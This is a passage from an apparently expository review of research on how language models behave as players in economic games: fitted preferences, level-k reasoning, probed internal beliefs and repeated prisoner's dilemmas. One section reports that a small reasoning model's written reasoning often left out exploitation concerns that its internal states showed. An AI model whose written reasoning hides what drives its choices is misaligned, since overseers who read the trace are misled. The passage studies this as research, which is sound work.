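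The researchers therefore fitted a richer utility function, which includes the Kantian part of *homo moralis* with weight κ. It also subtracts α for every point by which the player is behind (envy) and β for every point by which it is ahead (guilt). Guilt explains the pattern that altruism could not. Leaving κ aside, defecting on a cooperator is worth 90 − 80β, which is less than the 45 from cooperating once β exceeds 0.56. After a defection, the player can't get ahead, so guilt doesn't apply and the player defects.

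The estimates are below. Lu and colleagues report the amount of noise, and the last column converts it to precision per point.

| | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) | Morality (κ) | Precision (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human subjects** | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| **GPT-4o trained to be selfish** | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| **GPT-4o trained to be moral** | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

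The estimates for GPT-4o are hard to take literally. They would mean that it feels strong guilt and chooses four times as precisely as people do. But a player who weighed guilt against points would cooperate less when cooperating meant giving up more points, and GPT-4o does not.

A model that followed a fixed rule, such as "cooperate unless the other player has defected", would produce the same estimates. A fitted λ measures how consistently a player chooses, so it cannot be used to detect a mistake that the player makes every time. Lu and colleagues treat the estimates as a compact description of behaviour and do not claim to have found the model's real preferences.

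With the same prompts, OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini cooperated 1% to 2% of the time as first players, so the profile was not a lasting trait of OpenAI's models either.

### Training a model to have a known preference

Researchers who choose a model's preference can check whether the model acts on it and whether estimation recovers it. Lu and colleagues first described the agent in the prompt as selfish or as moral, and cooperation stayed high either way. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o (continued its training) on 400 worked examples for each of two types. The selfish type maximises its own points, and the moral type is *homo moralis* with κ = 0.5. Each example contained a sequential prisoner's dilemma with new payoffs, a fixed belief about the opponent, the reasoning and the optimal choice. For most examples, they kept only payoffs for which altruists or inequality-averse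 players would have chosen differently.

The training changed behaviour a great deal. As second player, the selfish version never cooperated. When the first player cooperated, the moral version always did the same in five of the six payoff tables, and did so 32% of the time in the table where mutual cooperation paid least. Its estimated κ was 0.41, not far from the target.

The selfish version always cooperated as first player, even though defecting would have earned it more given its own stated beliefs. In one table, it expected a 50% chance of cooperation if it cooperated and 47% if it defected, so cooperating would earn 27.5 points on average and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suspect that this behavior came from the training examples, many of which had cooperation as the best first move. The selfish version also returned money in 55% of trust games, although keeping it always earned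 more, and it rejected the lowest ultimatum offers.

The researchers trained the model on choices with no guilt and no morality, so the intended value of both parameters was zero, but the estimates were 0.22 and 0.17. Perhaps the training never produced a selfish player, or perhaps it produced one with a habit of cooperating first. The fitted utility function represents either case as a preference for fairness.

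Buchanan and Foster had more success on a narrower task. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose between investments with a set degree of risk aversion. For targets of 0.0045 and 0.0001, the estimates from choices not seen in training were 0.00456 and 0.000087. They trained the model's scores directly on thousands of menus and tested it on the same kind of choice. The selfish GPT-4o, by contrast, did worst where its 400 examples gave it the wrong habit or none.

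### Separating five kinds of imperfect choice

A single λ covers all mistakes with one number. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, replace it with five parameters and estimate them together with the preferences. An outcome gives the player *X* tokens and its partner *Y*, and has an environmental effect *E*. Up to a fixed unit, its utility is

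*m*[(1 − *s*)*X* + *sY*] − *i*|*X* − *Y*| + *eE*

Here *m* is the weight on money, *s* is the partner's share of that weight, *i* is the dislike of inequality and *e* is the weight on the environment. The absolute values of *m*, *i* and *e* must sum to 1. Without that condition, doubling all the weights and halving λ would leave every choice probability unchanged, so no data could separate the weights from λ. The *a* in the earlier utility function equals *s*/(1 − *s*), and cooperation becomes dominant in the standard prisoner's dilemma when *s* exceeds 0.4.

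The behavioural parameters are these:

- **Precision** is λ in the logit rule.
- **Discounting** (δ) is the weight on later rounds relative to the current one.
- **One-step planning** (ω) is the probability that the player ignores later rounds altogether.
- **Repetition** (*b*) raises or lowers the chance of choosing the previous action again.
- **Lapses** (ε) are choices made entirely at random.

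With *n* actions available, the probability of each one is

(1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_full + ωP_one] + ε/*n*

where P_full and P_one are logit probabilities with and without planning ahead.

Planning and preferences are easy to confuse. Suppose each token a player puts in a shared pot returns 0.6 tokens to the player and 0.8 to the partner, and the partner copies the player's last contribution. Contributing a token costs the player 0.4 tokens now and brings in 0.8 next round. A selfish player who plans ahead contributes if δ is above 1/2. A player who never looks ahead contributes if *s* is above 1/3. When both conditions hold, the two players act alike until the last round, when the selfish player stops contributing.

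Abels and colleagues used three games: a public goods game of this kind, a collective-risk dilemma, in which players must contribute enough to avoid a possible loss, and a common-pool game, in which they draw on a shared resource. Games lasted one to five rounds, with 500 scenarios for each game. The partner was a program, and the prompt disclosed its rule, so a wrong belief about the partner could not be mistaken for a preference. The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B with 24 written profiles that told the model what to value, and with no profile as a control.

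Fitting preferences and behaviour together predicted new choices better than assuming that the models acted optimally on the preferences in their instructions, or estimating the preferences while assuming near-perfect choice. So describing these models by their preferences alone leaves out something that helps to predict their choices. But the estimated split between preferences and mistakes may still be wrong. A low contribution can come from indifference to the partner, discounting or short-sightedness, and the researchers say that their method does not guarantee a unique answer. Their starting assumptions also favour optimal play, so where the data are ambiguous, the method will tend to attribute behaviour to preferences rather than mistakes.

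### Preferences in questionnaires and in games

The same researchers gave the models 15 choice tasks. Ten were tasks that economists already use to measure people's preferences, such as dividing money between oneself and a passive stranger, and the researchers designed the other five. They fitted the same utility function to the answers.

Without a profile, all three models valued the other person's money about as much as their own in these tasks, with *s* near 0.5, but *s* was close to zero in every game. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, an *s* near 0.5 would make cooperation dominant, while an *s* close to zero would make defection dominant. The models also put a high weight on the environment in the choice tasks and a much lower one in the games. In the final rounds of all three games, where there is nothing left to plan for, the models still earned more for themselves than their questionnaire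 preferences predicted, so poor planning cannot be the whole explanation.

The estimates agreed better between games. Across the profiles, preferences fitted in one game correlated with those fitted in another about as strongly as the written instructions did, and sometimes more strongly. When all the fitted parameters were carried over to a new game, they predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as optimal play on the instructed preferences in most cases. The exceptions were the predictions for Qwen in the common-pool game, and for Muse in the public goods game using parameters from the common-pool game. Parameters fitted in the collective-risk dilemma best predicted play in the other two games.

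This is decent evidence that something carries over, but weaker evidence of steady preferences. The researchers carried over the behavioural parameters along with the preferences, so the gain in prediction cannot be attributed to the preferences alone. The correlations also compare profiles with sharply different instructions. A model told to care only for itself in two games should look more selfish in both than a model told to care only for others, even if neither has a steady preference of its own.

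The profiles worked roughly as intended. Instructions to give the partner none or all of the weight on money produced average values of *s* of 0.05 and 0.93 in the games. Profiles with target weights on money of 1/3 and 1/2 were barely distinguishable, with estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. A profile that told the model to care only about the environment had a target environmental weight of 1. The estimated weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the common-pool game.

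### Consistency when there is no opponent

Some of this instability might come from the difficulty of strategic reasoning. Buchanan and Foster gave 12 models a task with no opponent. They asked the models to choose between investments, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, and to answer with a single letter.

The models did well on basic consistency. When one investment had a higher return and a lower risk, every model preferred it. The models also rarely preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided such cycles in 86% of the tested triples, and the other models did so in 96% or more. For these tests, the researchers presented each choice in both orders and averaged out the effect of position.

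The models did badly when the options changed in ways that should not matter. When two identical investments were labelled with different letters, most models strongly favoured one letter. On a scale where 1 means equal treatment, nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse than both shifted the odds between the original two in every model, but the size of the shift varied widely across models.

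Position bias matters more when the options are closer in value. In seven open models, position never decided the choice when one investment was clearly better, but it decided 14% of choices that traded return against risk and 42% of choices between options that were about equally good. This resembles a logit response, in which errors are rarer when they lose more payoff, except that these errors lean in a consistent direction. In a game, position bias is the greatest problem when a model is nearly indifferent between actions, as every player is in an equilibrium that requires it to mix them.

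All 12 models were averse to risk, and the estimated degree varied almost fourfold. The least risk-averse model prefers a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30% to a 6% return with a standard deviation of 10%, while the most risk-averse prefers the safer investment. For some models, the estimate depended on the wording. When the same choices were presented as a compact table, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated risk aversion fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, close to zero, while Gemma 4 31B's stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 under three wordings. Letting models reason first changed the estimates for all four models tested, in both directions, and strengthened their position bias.

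### Is a language model a preference type?

A language model behaves partly like the fixed types in models of indirect evolution. Its choices mostly form a consistent ranking, it does not pick options that are obviously worse, and its play in one game helps predict its play in another. "A moderately risk-averse type" fairly describes how Gemma 4 31B chooses investments.

It is much less fair to say that GPT-4o or Qwen has a type regardless of its instructions. One paragraph in the prompt can move the same model from near-total selfishness to near-total altruism, which is most of the range that evolutionary models allow across a whole population. If there is a type, it belongs to the combination of model and prompt, and probably reasoning setting too.

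Even that combination has a type only within a family of similar tasks. The three models that Abels and colleagues tested valued a passive stranger's money about as much as their own, but gave almost no weight to the earnings of a partner who also made a move. People are inconsistent too, but researchers trust the established tasks for people because their answers predict what they do when money is at stake. Language models' answers predict their behavior only weakly, so agents sorted by questionnaire could have quite different preferences in the game that determines which of them spread.

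## Predicting the opponent and acting on the prediction

A player with settled preferences can still miss its best response by predicting the opponent badly or by acting against its own prediction. Language models make both mistakes. They often misjudge how far others think ahead, and those that answer without written reasoning often pick the worse action even when the evidence in the prompt favours the better one.

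### Level-k reasoning and the beauty contest

In the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers tried to pick the faces that other readers would choose.

If the others pick at random, the average is about 50, so the best guess is two-thirds of that, or 33. If everyone works that out, the best guess is two-thirds of 33, or 22. Level-k reasoning turns this into a model of limited foresight. A level-0 player does not think about the others, and a level-k player best-responds to players of level k − 1. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) uses the formula 50 × (2/3)ᵏ for a level-k player's guess, which gives 50, 33, 22, 15, 10 and so on, approaching 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0,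 because at any higher shared guess each player would do better by going lower.

In a variant called the cognitive hierarchy model, players expect the others to be a mixture of all the levels below their own. A level-2 player who thinks that 40% of the others are level 0 and 60% are level 1 expects an average guess of 40 and guesses 27.

Every player above level 0 best-responds to its own belief about the others, so if it loses, its prediction was wrong. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, people guessed 36.7 on average, so the best guess was two-thirds of that, or 24.5. A level-2 player would have come close, and a player who chose the equilibrium would have lost. Playing well requires judging how many steps of reasoning the others take, which may be few.

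A guess alone does not show the reasoning behind it, so some experimenters also read players' arguments. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) sorts players' written arguments to their teammates by level. A level-1 player might expect the others to say 50 to 55 and suggest 35. A level-2 player realises that the others will best-respond too. If the others expect a guess of 60, they will say 40, so the team should say two-thirds of 40.

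### The levels that models play

Models tend to guess lower than people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues, models guessed about 18 where people guessed about 37. The models' guess was closer to equilibrium, but the ideal guess against those people would have been about 25.

A low guess may also come from memory, since many textbooks cover the beauty contest. In the review *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) argues that models retrieve published solutions to well-known games instead of working them out. Teo also cites an experiment in which people guessed lower when playing against language models.

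*BehaviorBench* (2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that the best won only 17% of its beauty contests. How poor that result is depends on group size, because an average player in a group of six would win about as often.

Teo ran the contest on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family from 2024. Guesses generally fell as the models grew, but two sizes broke the pattern. The model with 3 billion parameters guessed about 0.9 when Teo compressed it to four bits per parameter, and 44.5 at eight bits. The guess of 0.9 came from the heavier compression, even though it is level 10 on the level-k scale. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, guessed 44.44 almost every time. That is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model may have taken two steps from a starting point of 100. On the usual scale, which starts at 50, the same guess is below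 level 1.

Teo concludes that a model settles on a contribution level when it recognises the type of game and keeps that level from round to round. This is based on a ten-round public goods game in which four players each received 20 tokens per round, and every token put in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contributions rose at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. The largest model could still respond to a prediction, because when Teo told it what the others would contribute on average, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from them, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7.

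This is weaker evidence of a fixed level than it looks, because each group consisted of copies of one model. If no copy free-rides, contributions stay steady, and even a conditional cooperator that updates its beliefs perfectly has no reason to give less.

An earlier experiment suggests that models do use the record of play. In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, play 15 matrix games for 30 rounds each, and estimated the mix of reasoning levels that best explained their choices. A level-1 player best-responds to someone who picks at random. Without any record of earlier rounds, the models' average levels ranged from 0.66 to 1.13, so their choices took little account of their opponents' reasoning. When the prompt included the full record, all six averages rose, to between 1.03 and 1.54. Letting a model first discuss the game with a second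 copy of itself lowered the average for five of the six.

Liu and colleagues estimated levels of reasoning instead of comparing scores because a better reasoner can earn less. In one of their games, a player who picks at random earns 3 points on average, while an opponent who predicts this and best-responds earns 0.5. But the estimates depend on what each level is assumed to respond to. Llama 3.1 70B has the highest level of the six, 1.13, if each level responds only to the level just below. If each level responds to a mixture of all lower levels, Llama's level is 0.75, compared with 1.25 for GPT-4o.

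### Games that cannot reveal a level

In the prisoner's dilemma, one of those 15 games, a selfish player at level 1 or higher defects, so we cannot tell from its choice whether it thinks one step ahead or four.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, by Binchi Zhang and Atrisha Sarkar, gives a stranger example from a negotiation game that earlier researchers used to measure depth of reasoning. Two players each claim some items from a shared pool, and they get nothing if their claims overlap. If the pool holds five books and a level-0 player claims three, a level-1 player claims the remaining two. A level-2 player expects a claim of two, so it claims three, the same as the level-0 player.

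A better test gives each level its own action. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes one such test, the 11–20 game. Each player asks for 11 to 20 shekels and receives that amount, plus a bonus for asking for exactly one shekel less than the other player. A level-0 player asks for 20, a level-1 player for 19, a level-2 player for 18, and so on. Ariel Rubinstein and Ayala Arad, who designed the game, found that a mix of level-0 to level-3 players and some who chose at random best explained how people played.

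Zhang and Sarkar changed the numbers so that models could not rely on the published answer. In their version, players ask for 50 to 70 points and get a bonus of 24 for asking exactly two less than the opponent, or 8 for asking exactly one less. The choice falls by 2 at each level, from 70 at level 0 to 50 at level 10. They also invented a game for five players in a ring, in which the choices by level are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, so a model that only kept subtracting 3 would go wrong at the fourth step.

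### Ten levels deep

Zhang and Sarkar tested four models from 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. The opponents ranged from level 0 to level 9, so a correct answer required one to ten steps of reasoning. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasons. In the other, the model wasn't told this but could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves. These conditions resemble visible and hidden types in models of preference evolution. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the four models.

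| | Told the opponent's level | Shown 30 past moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Modified 11–20 game** | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
| **Ring game** | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| **All-pay auction** | 54–92.5% | 10–18% |
| **Nash demand game** | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

In an all-pay auction, both bidders pay their bids, but only the higher bidder wins the prize. In the Nash demand game, each player names the share they want, and if the demands add up to too much, the players get less or nothing.

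When the prompt gave the opponent's level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least accurate model in every game, but it was within one level of the target at least 91% of the time. Beyond level 4, it usually stopped one step short, although each step in its written reasoning was a correct best response. All four models almost always played the action that matched their stated reasoning. So models can follow far longer chains of best responses than people usually do. Zhang and Sarkar cite a 2024 experiment by Kader and Lee in which reasoning models used about three levels of reasoning in guessing games and people used less than two.

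The low scores in the right-hand column are harder to interpret. The past moves were noisy logit responses, but the scoring assumed an opponent who never erred. In the modified 11–20 game, a level-9 opponent should ask for 52, so the answer counted as correct was 50. The models identified this opponent almost exactly, yet in 64 of 80 trials they asked for 70, which Zhang and Sarkar count as falling back on the level-0 choice. But under the noise rule, the opponent asks for 52 only about 76% of the time. Asking for 50 therefore earns about 68 points on average, while asking for 70 guarantees 70, so the models probably made the better choice.

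The same problem affects the Nash demand game. A level-1 opponent should demand 19, but under the noise rule it demands 19 only about 41% of the time and often demands less. Against this opponent, demanding 18, the answer scored as correct, earns about 5.9 points on average, while demanding 15 earns about 10.5. Near-zero accuracy in this game therefore does not show that the models failed to learn from the record.

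The models clearly erred against level-0 opponents, where they stated the opponent's move correctly and then reasoned several steps too far. Models did better when their written reasoning considered what the opponent expected them to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 40% of such trials and 19% of the others, and the other three models showed smaller differences in the same direction. This reasoning may not have caused the better results, since it may simply be more likely to appear when the opponent's play is easy to predict.

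### A correct belief and a wrong action

Some models predict well and still choose badly. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a beauty contest experiment in which smaller models' stated intentions did not fit their stated beliefs, which led to poor guesses. A small matrix game shows what such a mismatch costs. These are one player's points:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
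|---|---|---|
| **Player plays A** | 6 | 2 |
| **Player plays B** | 3 | 7 |

Suppose the opponent plays B 70% of the time, and the player correctly believes this. Playing A earns 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.2 points on average. Playing B earns 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 7 = 5.8. If the player chooses A anyway, its belief-action gap is 2.6 points, the amount it loses by not acting on its correct prediction.

A less accurate prediction would have been enough. B is the better action whenever the opponent plays A less than 62.5% of the time, so a player who thinks the opponent is only 50% likely to play B should still choose B. In many games a rough belief is sufficient, and most of the loss comes from not acting on it.

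### Reading beliefs from internal states

Sobotka and colleagues measured this gap in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, using three games in which players must infer something hidden. The simplest was a repeated matrix game with two actions, where the opponent chose at random with fixed probabilities. The model saw the payoffs and up to 30 rounds of history, then chose its next action. In a version of Kuhn poker, three players each held one card from a deck of 20 and bet in up to three rounds. In The Chameleon, four players saw a list of 16 words, and all but one, the chameleon, knew which was the secret word. Each player gave a one-word clue, and then they voted on who the chameleon was.

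The researchers wanted to detect what a model had inferred, even if its output did not include it. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called an internal state. The researchers recorded one of these states just before the model chose its action. They then trained a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, to predict a hidden fact such as how often the opponent plays A. They tested the probe on games not used in training and called its prediction the model's internal belief. To get the stated belief, they gave the model the same history and asked it about the same fact.

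Internal beliefs were more accurate than stated beliefs for four of the five hidden facts, including the opponent's mix of actions and the cards in poker. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to use a cruder readout.

A probe might work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. To check this, the researchers trained the same kind of formula on the raw payoffs and history. It did no better than chance at finding a game's equilibrium or telling two types of opponent apart. The probe did much better on both, so the model must have done some of the computation. But the formula did almost as well as the probe at predicting the opponent's mix of moves, which takes little more than counting past moves. Calling that prediction an "internal belief" may therefore overstate it, because the model had the count available but may never have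 formed a belief from it.

Inferences that required several steps were harder. The researchers told the models that the opponent was one of two types. The probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time when each type had its own mix of actions. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type had separate mixes for red and blue rounds, and sometimes fell almost to chance when the types differed only in their payoffs and the model had to work out each type's equilibrium first.

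Yet Llama 3.1 70B chose the best response 94% of the time in that last condition, its best result. The researchers suggest that it acted directly on the payoffs and the record of play, without identifying the opponent's type. A model can therefore play well without the belief a theorist would attribute to it, and extra information about the opponent may not improve its play.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested for a similar mismatch between words and actions in medical decisions. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, what to do. If a model gives a set of patients the same 30% probability but recommends treatment more often for those who turn out to be ill, its actions contain information that its stated belief leaves out, whatever its preferences. They found such discrepancies,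 but these were small for the strongest models.

### How beliefs drift over a long game

To update its beliefs correctly, a player must follow Bayes' rule. In one of the prompts Sobotka and colleagues used, the first type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and the second type 63%. Each A the opponent plays should therefore multiply the odds of the second type by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25, however long the game has lasted. If the odds start even, the probability of the second type should rise to 69% after one A and 84% after two.

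The researchers correlated the models' actual updates with the correct ones, measuring both on a logarithmic scale. In early rounds, internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than stated ones. The correlation for internal beliefs had fallen to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Llama 3.1 70B's early updates were about the right size. Its later updates still went in the right direction but were too small, as the model reacted less and less to new evidence.

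The models' internal states also represented some rounds better than others. In round 15, the opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest to recover from Llama's internal state with probes, and the middle moves were the hardest. The researchers point out that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start, cheating in the middle and cooperating again near the end.

Models of preference evolution assume that learning is much faster than selection. Slow updating could undermine this assumption, and a player that stops reacting to evidence after ten rounds might never finish learning.

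### What the gap costs

Sobotka and colleagues measured how much models lose by not acting on their beliefs, using 1,000 repeated matrix games with random payoffs between 0 and 10. They compared each model's own choice with the best response to its internal belief about the opponent. For all three models, the best response earned more in about 95% of games. It also did nearly as well as a best response to the opponent's actual behavior. For Llama 3.1 70B, it captured 96.2% of the possible improvement.

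The 95% figure measures how often the models could have done better, not by how much. The researchers scored each model on the probabilities it gave to both actions, so a model that put 90% on the right action still counts as having room to improve. But best responses to the internal belief also earned more when the researchers scored only the model's most probable action.

A more useful measure of the gap is the share of the distance from random play to optimal play that a model covered. Llama 3.1 70B covered 34.4%. In the small matrix game above, random play averages 4.5 points and the best response averages 5.8. A player who covered 34.4% of that distance would average about 4.95 points, which is the average from choosing B 67% of the time.

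Part of the gap comes from the bias towards particular letters. When the best response was labelled A, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%. When it was labelled B, the probability was lower and varied widely, even when the belief clearly favoured B. The bias towards A remained when the researchers changed the order of the options.

The researchers also changed the model's beliefs directly by adding the probe's weights to its internal state, which should make it expect a different mix of actions from the opponent. In the matrix games, this moved the model's choices in the expected direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The belief therefore influences the action, but only weakly. Alternatively, the model may act on a richer representation of the opponent that the probe only partly captures.

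Writing the internal belief into the prompt had a much stronger effect on the models' actions and reduced the letter bias, but it did not consistently raise their payoffs. If the models' only problem were putting their beliefs into words, telling them those beliefs should have helped.

These results come from mid-sized open models that had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out calculations. They were also told that players may adapt their strategies, although the opponent never did. A model might therefore have expected the opponent to change its play, which would have been a reason to depart from the best response to the opponent's past moves.

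### Newer models and written reasoning

Sobotka and colleagues repeated the tests that don't require access to a model's internal states with GPT-5.4 mini, which answered directly, and with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering.

The gap between GPT-5.4 mini's predictions and its actions nearly closed in matrix games with two actions, where best-responding to its own stated belief would have earned more in only 8.5% of trials. With three actions, the figure rose to 28.1%. A third action adds another expected payoff to calculate and compare, and a model that answers immediately has to do all of this internally. Many of the games economists study have far more than three actions, so good play in the smallest games is weak evidence that a model will play well in those.

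Written reasoning improved most of the other results. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated much more accurate beliefs in almost all settings and showed little letter bias, while GPT-5.4 mini favoured B. When the opponent's mix depended on the colour of the round, the reasoning models identified the opponent's type more often than in the simpler version, because they could use the extra evidence. Their updates still drifted away from Bayes' rule over time, though more slowly. The researchers read some of Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning and found that it stated its belief about the opponent before choosing an action.

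They did not measure the payoff gap for the two reasoning models. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and Sarkar's experiment, where models that reasoned in writing almost always acted on the beliefs they stated. For current models that reason before they answer, wrong predictions are probably a bigger problem than wrong responses to those predictions.

### Inside a reasoning trace

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) also followed the two steps, sentence by sentence, in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model. The model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, in 50 games against each of five fixed strategies. One always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. Tit-for-tat cooperated first and then copied the model's last move, and grim trigger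 cooperated until the model defected, then defected in every later round. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and stated that there was a 70% chance of another round.

The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about what kind of opponent it faced and one about what it would do. The table shows how often the model identified the opponent and the probability it gave to the best move, both before any reasoning and at the end of its reasoning.

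| Opponent | Identified, before | Identified, after | Best move, before | Best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| **Always defects** | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| **Random** | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| **Grim trigger** | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning improved play against every opponent except tit-for-tat, but much of the change was a general shift towards defection. Before reasoning, the model gave defection a probability of 27% to 34% against four of the five opponents, including tit-for-tat. After reasoning, that probability was 83% to 94% against the three opponents whose moves did not depend on the model's, where defecting is always best. It also rose to 65% against tit-for-tat, where cooperating is best. The model did adapt to its opponent, but far less than its improved play suggests.

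The model recognised the random opponent only a quarter of the time but still played well, because it defects when it is unsure. Against tit-for-tat, it had to identify its opponent to do well. Rounds tended to end in cooperation when it identified tit-for-tat correctly and in defection when it did not.

For every opponent, changes in the model's belief within a trace predicted later changes in its intended action better than changes in the action predicted later changes in belief. The belief typically settled 29% of the way through the trace when the opponent always defected, and 88% of the way through when the opponent played tit-for-tat. The intended action settled near the very end in all cases. This is consistent with the model predicting first and then responding, although the timing alone cannot prove that the belief caused the action.

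With more reasoning, the model sometimes abandoned a correct belief. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended up wrong about tit-for-tat, it had held the right answer earlier in the trace. In one such round, it identified tit-for-tat, then reconsidered an old defection in the record and changed its answer.

The written reasoning was also incomplete. The researchers used a method that estimates which words a model's internal state makes it more likely to produce. Words about exploitation often appeared in these estimates, and in 74% of the rounds where they did, the model wrote none of them. An experimenter who reads only the written reasoning may therefore not notice when the risk of exploitation affects the choice.

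In games against tit-for-tat, the average probability the model gave to the right opponent fell from 56% in the first ten rounds to 43% in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%. Once both players have defected for ten rounds, tit-for-tat looks exactly like an opponent who always defects. The model defects because it expects defection, and tit-for-tat defects in return, so the model never sees evidence against its false belief. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium when every player best-responds to beliefs that their observations never contradict.

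The model can escape mutual defection only by testing its belief about the opponent. With a 70% chance of another round, continued mutual defection yields an expected 1/0.3 = 3.3 points. The model could instead cooperate for two rounds and keep cooperating if the opponent joins in. Against tit-for-tat, this plan yields an expected 0.7 × 3/0.3 = 7 points. Against an opponent who always defects, it yields 1.7 points less than continued defection. Even this simple test is worthwhile if the model thinks there is at least a 32% chance that it is facing tit-for-tat.

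## Repeated prisoner's dilemmas: reciprocity, last rounds and exploitation

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the best response depends on how the opponent reacts, so constant defection can earn fewer points than constant cooperation. Most experimenters report how often a model cooperated, but few work out how often it should have cooperated to earn the most points. Without that benchmark, readers cannot tell from a cooperation rate whether a model plays best responses.

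### The best reply to each opponent

Suppose the game has the standard payoffs and lasts ten rounds, and both players know this. The table gives the best reply to each of five fixed strategies, and the points that reply and three simple rules earn against it.

| Opponent | Best reply | Best reply | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat or grim trigger** | Cooperate nine times, then defect | 32 | 30 | 14 | 30 |
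| **Always cooperates** | Always defect | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| **Always defects** | Always defect | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| **Random (average)** | Always defect | 30 | 15 | 30 | 21.75 |

The best reply to tit-for-tat cooperates in 90% of rounds. A habitual defector scores 18 points less than that reply, and a habitual cooperator only 2 points less. The best reply to an unconditional cooperator never cooperates, so a habitual defector matches it, while a habitual cooperator scores 20 points less.

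Even against the same opponent, players with the same cooperation rate can earn different amounts. A player who cooperates in half of ten rounds against tit-for-tat earns 21 points by defecting five times and then cooperating five times, 24 by doing the reverse, and 28 by alternating, starting with cooperation.

Players usually don't know which strategy they face, and tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation look identical until somebody defects. A player could test the opponent by defecting in round one, cooperating in round two and then adapting. Compared with cooperating nine times and then defecting, this test gains 16 points against an unconditional cooperator, loses 1 against tit-for-tat and loses 20 against grim trigger. A player who thinks the three are equally likely loses points on average by testing, so it can be sensible to cooperate even when the opponent turns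 out to be an unconditional cooperator.

A player who cares only about points and knows that round ten is the last should defect in it, whoever the opponent is. Caution is no reason to cooperate then, because there are no later rounds. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version that judged cooperation by backward induction even though its prompts did not include the number of rounds.

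### Twenty-five models over ten rounds

Affonso's study of April 2026 has the widest range of models, 25 from seven developers. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies, with five trials of each combination. The other nine, which were stronger, played only the fixed strategies, with one trial each. The prisoner's dilemma had 13 fixed strategies, including all five in the table above. The models always knew the number of rounds.

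Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in coordination games, where they matched their partners between 62% and 85% of the time. The table shows cooperation rates for the nine models whose round-by-round results Affonso published.

| | All rounds | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
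| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 71.5% | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 70.9% | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 70.4% | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 90.4% | 4.1% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 69.0% | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 56.2% | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
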